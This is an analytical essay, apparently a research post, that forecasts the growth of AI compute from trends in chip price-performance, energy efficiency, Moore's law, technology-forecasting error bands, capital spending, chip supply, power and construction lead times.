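The most serious objection is that the 1.4-fold annual gain in compute per dollar may depend on rising budgets. Chip makers fund research from sales, and each new generation has cost more to develop than the last. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, and gains in compute per dollar could slow to almost nothing. Compute growth at constant spending would then fall well short of 37% a year.

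Nesov answered that chip advances take many years, so the current boom's effect on efficiency has yet to show. He added that price-performance seems to be keeping to its historical trend, and that even while Moore's law continued, it was always hard to predict what would sustain it. He offered the trend as a starting point and agreed that growth would slow even more if the trend failed. Phones and other products also pay for better chip manufacturing, alongside AI budgets.

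A more detailed forecast from the same debate comes very close to 37% a year. It assumes that no AI will be able to match people at most work by 2045. Speed per area then grows about 25% a year, as progress in packing transistors onto chips slows, and the chip area a dollar buys grows about 10% a year. Together these give growth of about 37.5%. But the 10% includes a one-time fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins, much more than Nesov thought possible. Without that gain, cheaper manufacturing adds only about 5% a year, and the total falls to 31%.

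### Energy efficiency and constant spending

The power needed to run each year's new chips equals their total speed divided by their energy efficiency, or speed per watt. If spending is constant, that power grows from year to year when price-performance improves faster than efficiency, and shrinks when price-performance improves more slowly.

Estimates of efficiency, like those of speed, vary with the number format. The 2023 study's 26% a year is for 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years, and gave its efficiency figures in 16-bit arithmetic with tensor cores. The difference in format probably explains much of the gap between the two rates. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, and Meta's MTIA chip, the most efficient at the time, reached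 2.1 trillion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the energy efficiency of whole clusters grew 34% a year. That figure includes cooling and power conversion, but almost all of the gain came from better chips. Data centers already lose little of their electricity to cooling and conversion, so little is left to save there.

Most of these rates are slightly below the growth of price-performance. Only Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per watt improved faster than speed per dollar. The rated power of Nvidia's data-center chips grew only 4.6% a year while their prices grew 14.8%, so rated power per dollar fell each year. The table shows what different combinations would mean for a constant budget.

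| Price-performance | Energy efficiency | Power needs of each year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 37% a year | 26% a year (2023 study, 32-bit) | up 9% a year |
| 37% a year | 34% a year (leading clusters) | up 2% a year |
| 49% a year | 40% a year (leading chips, 16-bit) | up 6% a year |
| 41% a year | about 55% a year (Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit) | down 9% a year |

The Nvidia figures are not adjusted for inflation, so a budget that kept up with prices would see a slightly smaller fall. In every case the change is small compared with today's growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year because demand for compute has grown much faster than efficiency. Compute additions are growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power needs of new chips are growing about 1.8-fold a year.

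Total power use would keep rising for a while even if each year's new chips used as much power as the previous year's, because the old chips would still be running. If companies retired chips after five years, power use would level off after five years of such purchases, but total compute would keep growing.

The same arithmetic applies if electricity, not money, is fixed. A company with a full data center can still raise its compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, but over the long run only as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by 26% a year, the compute that a given power supply can support doubles every three years, compared with about every two years at 40%.

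## How long exponential trends in technology have lasted

Chips can drive compute growth only as long as they keep improving, and technologies with long records are the best evidence of how long such growth lasts. AI also has a short record. In 2018, OpenAI published a growth rate for training compute, other people projected it forward, and the outcome is now known.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

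OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. The largest of its 15 systems, AlphaGo Zero, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold rise over the same period.

The main part of the post, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gave reasons why the trend could last several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Startups were promising more efficient AI chips, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. OpenAI warned that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, and that past growth could not be used to predict when. But it thought nobody should be confident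 of a slowdown in the short term.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, cited the trend as a reason to think that artificial general intelligence might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, estimated that without better hardware the largest training run would cost $1 billion to $10 billion in 2023 and ten times that in 2024, and called the trend unsustainable.

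By 2021, Lyzhov thought the rapid growth in AI compute had already ended. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, he counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest runs from 2018 to 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have taken a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated training costs using Google's cloud price for TPUs, about $450 for 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. A model on the trend line with a 3.4-month doubling time would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than the entire US economy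 produces in a year by June 2026.

Lohn and Musser also calculated the effect of better chips. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP five months later, in November 2026. Doubling every two years, or growing 41% a year, would delay this only to May 2027. Progress at about the rate at which individual chips improve therefore makes little difference to a total that grows 11-fold a year. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, if it had not broken already.

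The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months did not last. If it had, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have used about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a size that no model in Epoch AI's data reached until 2025. By July 2025 it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4, which came out that month.

But growth slowed much less than some people expected. Epoch AI's estimates give a 1,600-fold rise in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4, although CSET's later overview, *Summary of Scaling AI*, reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the rise in the training compute of leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years. That is a doubling about every 5.5 months, slower than OpenAI's figure and far faster than Lyzhov's.

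Sevilla and colleagues attribute both extremes to small samples that mix regular-scale models with the much larger ones that a few companies started to train around 2016. OpenAI's data began before this jump in scale and ended after it. If the jump accounts for 100-fold of the 300,000-fold rise and happened only once, the remaining 3,000-fold rise corresponds to a doubling every 5.4 months, almost the same as Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for regular-scale models. Lyzhov's comparison started after the jump, when the companies training the larger models had little room for another.

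The slower trend before 2012 lasted much longer than the 3.4-month doubling trend that followed, which lasted about six years. In an addendum to its post, OpenAI found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to the rate that Sevilla and colleagues later found for the years before 2010. Periods of high and low investment in AI had little effect on this trend. The older figures are uncertain by up to a factor of ten, but errors of that size make little difference to a growth rate measured over 53 years.

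### Moore's law and its revisions

The best-known long trend in technology is Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the type of chip with the lowest cost per component had doubled about every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, to about 65,000 components in 1975.

That forecast came true, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, but in 1975 Moore lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. This cut the expected increase over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. Mollick (2006) contrasts the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" for companies with this early change in the rate.

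At the slower rate, the trend has lasted about half a century. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, which is a doubling about every two years.

Several improvements produced that growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the effect of larger chips from that of smaller parts. Manufacturers had narrowed the lines on a chip from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone let them fit about 25 times as many structures into the same area. The H100 also has about 68 times the area of the 4004, so the number of transistors per square millimeter grew about 29% a year, while the number per chip grew about 41%. Chips can't get much larger, because the machines that print them can expose only a little more area than the H100 already covers.

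The steady exponential trend in chip density has also depended on exponential growth in research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort grew by about 7% a year while the rate of progress stayed the same, so each researcher's contribution to that rate halved about every ten years. This supports the objection to Nesov's forecast, that chip progress would slow if spending stopped rising.

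Sales from the AI boom may be able to pay for further progress in chips for some time. Research effort grew 18-fold over more than 40 years, or about 7% a year, while quarterly spending on AI chips grew 16-fold in less than three years. However, chip makers spend only part of their revenue on research, and more money cannot solve every physical problem.

### The end of clock-speed growth

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take per second. Intel's 386 processor ran at 16 megahertz (MHz), or 16 million steps a second, in 1985, its Pentium at 66 MHz in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3,800 MHz in late 2004. Clock speed therefore grew about 33% a year over those 19 years, close to the 37% rate for compute.

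Growth in processor clock speed then almost stopped. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6,000 MHz, growth of a little over 2% a year. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have passed 1 million MHz.

Clock speeds had risen because smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage. Each transistor used less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run them faster without overheating. By the mid-2000s, designers could not lower the voltage much more, because transistors were leaking too much current even when switched off. Raising clock speeds further then produced more heat than a cooling system could remove at a reasonable cost.

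Processor clock speeds rose about 21% a year from 1985 to 1993 and 41% a year from 1993 to 2004, so growth sped up before the trend ended. Someone forecasting from the speeds alone would have had reason to raise the forecast, although measurements of power and heat gave reason to lower it.

After clock speeds stopped rising, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and designers used them to build processors with several cores, each of which can work on a separate task. GPUs have many more cores, which suits AI training. Programs that do one step after another sped up more slowly than before, but total operations per second kept growing.

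### Has price-performance grown faster than exponentially?

Some people argue that long-term growth in computing is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. The best-known version of this claim is in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which covers mechanical calculators and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Kurzweil estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

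*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that studies of computers over long periods indicate faster-than-exponential improvement, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

However, a curve with one sharp bend can look as if it accelerates smoothly. The economist William Nordhaus, in a study that Farmer and Lafond cite, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Slow growth before a break and fast growth after it would make the average rate rise, but that would be no reason to expect it to rise again.

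Later decades provide stronger evidence against acceleration. Lohn and Musser found surprisingly little research, but their sources suggest that the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, or about 35% growth a year. In the 2010s the doubling time lengthened to between three and five years, or 15% to 26% growth a year. At cloud prices, Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 V100, although shorter number formats made training two to three times faster.

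At one doubling a year, a dollar would buy about 33 million times as much computing in 2026 as in 2001. At one doubling every 2.3 years, or about 35% growth a year, it would buy about 1,900 times as much. Estimates of growth in computing per dollar for recent AI chips are mostly between 30% and 50% a year, much closer to the slower rate. Growth near 37% a year has a precedent lasting roughly 80 years, though growth was slow in some of those decades.

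### Testing forecasts on the past

Examples such as Moore's law and clock speed can mislead, because people remember the most striking cases. To find out how often such trends hold, researchers have tested forecasting rules on many technologies by hindcasting. They make a forecast using only the data available in some past year, then compare it with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. The technologies included chemicals, energy, computer hardware and other products such as beer. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative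 production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so it doubled at regular intervals and the two laws gave nearly the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

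Moore's law and Wright's law make very different forecasts for AI chips if sales slow down. Suppose that speed per dollar grows by 37% a year while the total computing speed ever sold grows 2.9-fold a year, about its recent rate. If growth in that total then fell to 37% a year, speed per dollar would still grow by 37% a year under Moore's law, but by only about 10% under Wright's law. We can't tell from past prices which law is right, because production of most technologies in the sample rarely fell or stalled. The 10% is probably too low, though, since AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making phone and computer chips.

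Forecasts get much less accurate over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues measured the error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error grew steadily with the number of years ahead. From data on solar electricity up to 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is a factor of 2 after 11 years and about 5 after 21.

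Farmer and Lafond also tried to predict the size of the forecast errors. They kept the 53 of 66 technologies that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They fitted each trend to only five yearly changes in cost and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all.

Five of the 66 technologies improved by more than 37% a year, and none of the others improved by more than about 13%. The table converts the paper's rates of cost decline into growth in how much a dollar buys.

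| Technology | Years of data | Growth per dollar per year | Noise, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 65% | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 57% | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 79% | 0.32 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 43% | 0.29 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 132% | 0.83 |

Growth of 37% a year is rare among technologies, but at least two kinds of computer hardware improved faster than that for almost four decades. Technologies that improved faster also had a higher K, the standard deviation of the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, which means their progress varied more from year to year.

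### A random walk with drift

A log-linear fit treats the trend line as fixed and each year's deviation from it as temporary. If chips fall behind the line for a year, the fit predicts that they will catch up. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, the model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. A shock in this model is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. A generation of chips that arrives a year late therefore delays the whole forecast by a year.

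Forecast error grows with the number of years ahead, τ, because shocks accumulate and the forecaster estimates the drift from only m past years. The variance of the forecast error is K² × (τ + τ²/m), where τ comes from the shocks and τ²/m from the estimated drift. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equal 20 years ahead.

In practice the errors were larger, because a good year tended to be followed by another good year and a bad year by another bad one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a parameter, θ, that carries part of each shock into the following year. A value of 0.63 matched the errors that they found, which made the squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. The full formula is

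variance = K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

A forecasting formula applied to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond's method is biased because they used complete records to choose their 53 technologies. They left out 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which would fail to improve. People also collect more data on products that succeed. Forecast errors are therefore probably larger for technologies chosen without hindsight.

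Technology forecasts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes six energy technologies whose costs fell faster than every method predicted.

### An error band for 37% a year

The formula gives an error band for speed per dollar if it has grown by 37% a year for 20 years. At that rate, its natural logarithm rises by 0.315 a year. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line relating the noise, K, to the speed of improvement: K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly change in the logarithm. For 37% growth, K is 0.26.

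For a forecast ten years ahead, the term in square brackets is 37.6. Dividing it by 1 + θ², which is 1.40, gives 27, and multiplying by K² gives a variance of 1.81, so the standard deviation is 1.35. A 95% band extends about two standard deviations, or 2.7, each way, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the central forecast by about 15. The central forecast is a 23-fold increase, so the band runs from 1.6-fold to about 340-fold.

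| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% band | Average growth per year within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 times | 0.8 to 2.3 times | −19% to 133% |
| 5 | 4.8 times | 0.9 to 26 times | −2% to 92% |
| 10 | 23 times | 1.6 to 340 times | 5% to 79% |
| 20 | 540 times | 6 to 46,000 times | 10% to 71% |

The plausible range for total growth widens with time, while the range for the average annual rate narrows because good and bad years partly cancel out. Twenty years of steady 37% growth would make 37% the best single guess for the next ten years, but the average rate over that decade could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 79%.

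The width of the ten-year band depends most on K, the noise level. Here K comes from a fitted line, and only five fast-improving technologies pull that line toward high values. Transistor costs were steadier than the line implies, with noise of about half the yearly change. If speed per dollar were equally steady, the band would run from about 5-fold to 110-fold, or 17% to 60% a year. The published estimates for AI chips cover too few generations to show which noise level is right.

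The band does not apply to totals such as capacity additions, because Farmer and Lafond tested only costs. They suspect that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. They cite nuclear power, for which a 1980 forecast based on past production would have been far too high, and wind power, whose growth rate changed abruptly around 1988.

Their main example of growth in a total is solar energy, which grew 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. They projected that at this rate solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. But solar electricity generation rose only about 15-fold from 2013 to 2024, or 28% a year. At the old rate it would have risen about 49-fold. So a total that has grown faster than 37% a year for 30 years can still slow enough over the next decade to fall well short of a forecast based on its past growth.

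### Why exponential and S-shaped curves look alike

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve,

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, r is the continuous growth rate at the start and t₀ is the midpoint, the time when x reaches half of L. The growth rate at any time is r × (1 − x/L). At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. It falls to half only at the midpoint.

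The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by about 37% a year. One has no ceiling, another has a ceiling of 1,000 and the last has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| 15 | 112 | 101 | 53 |
| 20 | 542 | 352 | 85 |

After ten years, the quantity with a ceiling of 100 is only 18% below the exponential, which is less than the noise in a single year in Farmer and Lafond's model. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the quantity's values over those ten years explains more than 99.9% of the variation and gives growth of about 35% a year. Extended to year 20, the line gives a forecast of about 390, more than four times the 85 that the quantity actually reaches.

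Fitting a logistic curve does not solve the problem, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. At year ten, the data cannot reliably distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000 or from none at all. The curve would reach its midpoint in year 15 with the lower ceiling and year 22 with the higher one. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison in which a model of technologies competing like species in an ecosystem predicted better than both logistic curves and Moore's law.

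A long exponential trend can also consist of several S-curves, one after another. OpenAI's post divides the growth of training compute into stages. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, until adding more brought smaller gains. Researchers then found training methods that could use many more chips in parallel. Each method had a limit, but total compute kept growing because another method became available in time. Similarly, parallel chips kept computing performance growing after clock speeds stopped rising. Such a trend doesn't guarantee that another method will arrive.

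There is less warning of a slowdown when growth is faster. A quantity that starts out growing by 37% a year takes seven years to go from 10% of its ceiling to 50%. That takes 2.4 years at the 2.5-fold annual growth of capacity additions, and only 1.4 years at the fivefold growth of frontier training compute. A higher ceiling also adds less time when growth is faster. Raising it tenfold delays the halfway point by 7.3 years at 37% a year, 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth and 1.4 years at fivefold growth. Since the growth curve reveals so little about where the ceiling is, an estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how much money, electricity and chip production will be available.

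## Limits on money, chips, power and building time, and the projections to the 2030s

Money, chips (including their memory) and electricity could each hold back the growth of AI compute, and building time limits how quickly companies can get more of all three. As of late 2026, none of these limits is tight enough to slow growth to 37% a year, but together they make it hard to keep growing 2.5-fold a year into the 2030s.

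### Spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on lasting assets such as servers and buildings. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet account for much of the world's AI capex. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that the 2026 total is nearly three times that of 2024. That is growth of about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

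Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If capex grew 70% a year, it would double three more times by late 2030 and reach nearly 8% of today's world output.

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together invested $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion they took in from their operations. *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes based on a Reuters analysis, reports that this had never happened before in data going back to 2011. Capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year, while operating cash had grown 29%.

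If capex keeps growing by 70% a year and operating cash by 29%, capex will double in about 16 months and exceed the five companies' operating cash by almost $500 billion a year. A second doubling would widen the gap to about $1.6 trillion a year. By this rough estimate, the companies seem able to fund one more doubling with heavy borrowing, and a second only if AI starts to earn them much more.

Investors have become nervous. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a large fall in technology shares in late October to the spending plans of five companies, which could reach $828 billion this year. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a November survey by Bank of America in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Meta plans to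 raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and the rating agency S&P has lowered the outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative.

But lenders are still lending. Microsoft's latest bond sale, of $25 billion, drew about $115 billion in orders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that a plan Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year has led to nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and TPUs that the company will use. In the larger deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected debt pays 8.5%.

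Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute, which is reasonable for the next year or two. However, the financing deals depend on guarantees from suppliers such as Broadcom and Google, whose own income depends on the AI boom. If demand for AI fell, the borrowers and the guarantors would get into financial trouble at the same time.

Analysts expect capital spending by the four companies to grow more slowly in 2027. Their average forecast is $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a note from the investment bank Jefferies. That is about 42% more than in 2026. If the share spent on chips stays the same and speed per dollar improves by 37% to 49%, capacity additions would roughly double in 2027, compared with 2.5-fold growth now. In the same note, the Jefferies strategist Christopher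 Wood suggests the spending race may peak in 2026. If he is right and spending stays flat, additions would grow only as fast as speed per dollar.

### Chips and memory

Three parts of chip production matter most. Factories print circuits on silicon wafers, and need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make the most advanced chips. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

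Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, estimated that packaging and memory would limit growth in AI chip production to 1.65 times a year until 2027. Wafers would not be the limit at first, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. AI companies could get more wafers by taking a larger share from phones and computers.

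This source of growth runs out as the share becomes large, and AI chip production can then grow only as fast as the factories do. Dean therefore expected growth in chip production to slow to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027. He also assumed that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same area of silicon. Together, these would make the amount of compute added each year grow by about 69% a year. Even with tight wafer supply, compute would grow much faster than 37% a year if chips keep improving at the usual pace.

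Supply already seems tight in 2026. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeds supply. Globes reports in its account of Intel's results that higher memory prices are holding back sales of personal computers.

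### Power and construction

Chips need buildings with electricity, so construction shows how much capacity can open about two years later. Cleanview (2026), a company that tracks data centers, used satellite images to record when developers in the United States started constructing each building. It measures the buildings by their power in gigawatts (GW). For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW.

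| Period in 2026 | Construction starts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 11.7 GW, 96 buildings | Record quarter |
| Third quarter | 8.4 GW, 65 buildings | 28% less than in the second quarter, 55% more than a year earlier |
| October | 4.6 GW | Second-largest month on record, nearly double October 2025 |

If November and December match October, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW. But three buildings, one for Anthropic, one for Microsoft, and one for Oracle and OpenAI, made up over a third of October's total. With projects this large, a single month can shift the trend either way, and the third-quarter fall may reflect only the timing of a few sites.

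Data centers under construction are a better guide to the next two years. The US has 65 GW of data centers in operation and another 58 GW under construction. If developers finish all of it in two years and close none, capacity will grow by about 38% a year. This figure is for the power capacity of all data centers, so AI compute should grow faster as AI takes a growing share and chips become more efficient.

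State politics could reduce later construction. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or already imposed a pause on new data centers, and these states hold 41% of planned US capacity. Most of the pledges affect projects that have not started construction. In the worst case, all of that capacity is lost and none of it moves elsewhere. If construction would otherwise double every year, as it did in the last 12 months, this would delay it by about nine months. A longer pause that spread to more states would delay it further.

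Data centers worldwide used 64 GW in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects this to quadruple by the end of 2030, according to Satariano and colleagues. That is growth of about 32% a year. With chips becoming 26% to 34% more efficient each year, the computing this power supports would grow by 66% to 77% a year, even if AI's share of the total did not rise.

### Lead times

Lead time is the time between a decision to build and the start of operation. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times would slow the growth of compute because they get longer as projects get bigger. The table gives its estimates for an AI company's total investment in compute.

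| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

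The argument also depends on investors scaling up in steps. Nobody knows how much a model a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. If they wait for each step to finish, the lead time sets the maximum growth rate. A two-year lead time allows compute to grow about 3.2-fold a year, and a five-year lead time about 1.6-fold. Growth would fall to 37% a year only if each tenfold step took 7.3 years, which is longer than any lead time in the table.

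Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens lead times by about a year, although its discussion of uncertainty also mentions eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase to the 2030 date gives only about 2032, so the estimate must assume that delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

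Even the slower path is faster than 37% a year. Investment would grow by about 52% a year to go from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, and with better chips, compute would double every year. The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Lead times may still matter later, since companies decided around 2024 to build the sites that open in 2026. But lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

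### How one company can outgrow the world

The compute of a leading AI company can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the total. Its share grows by the ratio of the two growth factors. If s is its share today, the time until it reaches a share S is

years = ln(S/s) / ln(company's growth factor / world's growth factor).

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew 5-fold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share would double every year, from 12.5% (the middle of this range) to 100% after three years. After that, OpenAI's compute could grow no faster than the world's.

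| Company's growth per year | World's growth per year | Time from 12.5% to 50% | Time from 12.5% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 3.4 times (Dean's forecast) | 2.25 times | 3.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |

No company is likely to get near 100%, so the 50% column is more realistic, though probably still too generous. Five leading developers used just under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 1.6 times as fast as the world's, they would use all of it in about a year and a half. Some of the rest runs other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, and the owners of that compute won't give it up without a good offer.

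Spending data suggest that the two largest buyers are still taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

When this headroom runs out, leading companies can maintain their growth only if the whole industry grows faster. Epoch AI calculates that 4-fold growth would then require total capex to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. A developer could still put a larger share of its own compute into one training run. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain 5-fold growth in training compute for another one to two years.

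### Projections for the world's total

In a newspaper article, Satariano and colleagues project that the number of AI chips will grow from 20 million in August 2026 to 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 30 months, so the total would reach 200 million in February 2029, only about two months later than projected.

But the starting date is wrong. Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents is for the end of 2025. Doubling every nine months from then would give four doublings, or 320 million, by the end of 2028. Reaching only 200 million means growing about 2.15 times a year, or doubling every 11 months. The 2028 total therefore already includes a slowdown from the nine-month doubling time. That total would fit capacity additions that double about once a year, which is close to what the spending forecasts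 for 2027 imply.

Dean's forecast of April 2025 is the easiest to check against later data. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, slightly more than he expected. If it grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million, also above his forecast. Dean based the forecast on chip production, and it is much less speculative than the AI 2027 scenario it belongs to, in which AI systems far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027.

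Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an unsigned forecast that builds on the AI Futures Project's work, projects a stronger slowdown. It shows growth falling from 3.4 times a year historically to 2.2 today and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because EUV machines are in limited supply. Total AI capacity would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

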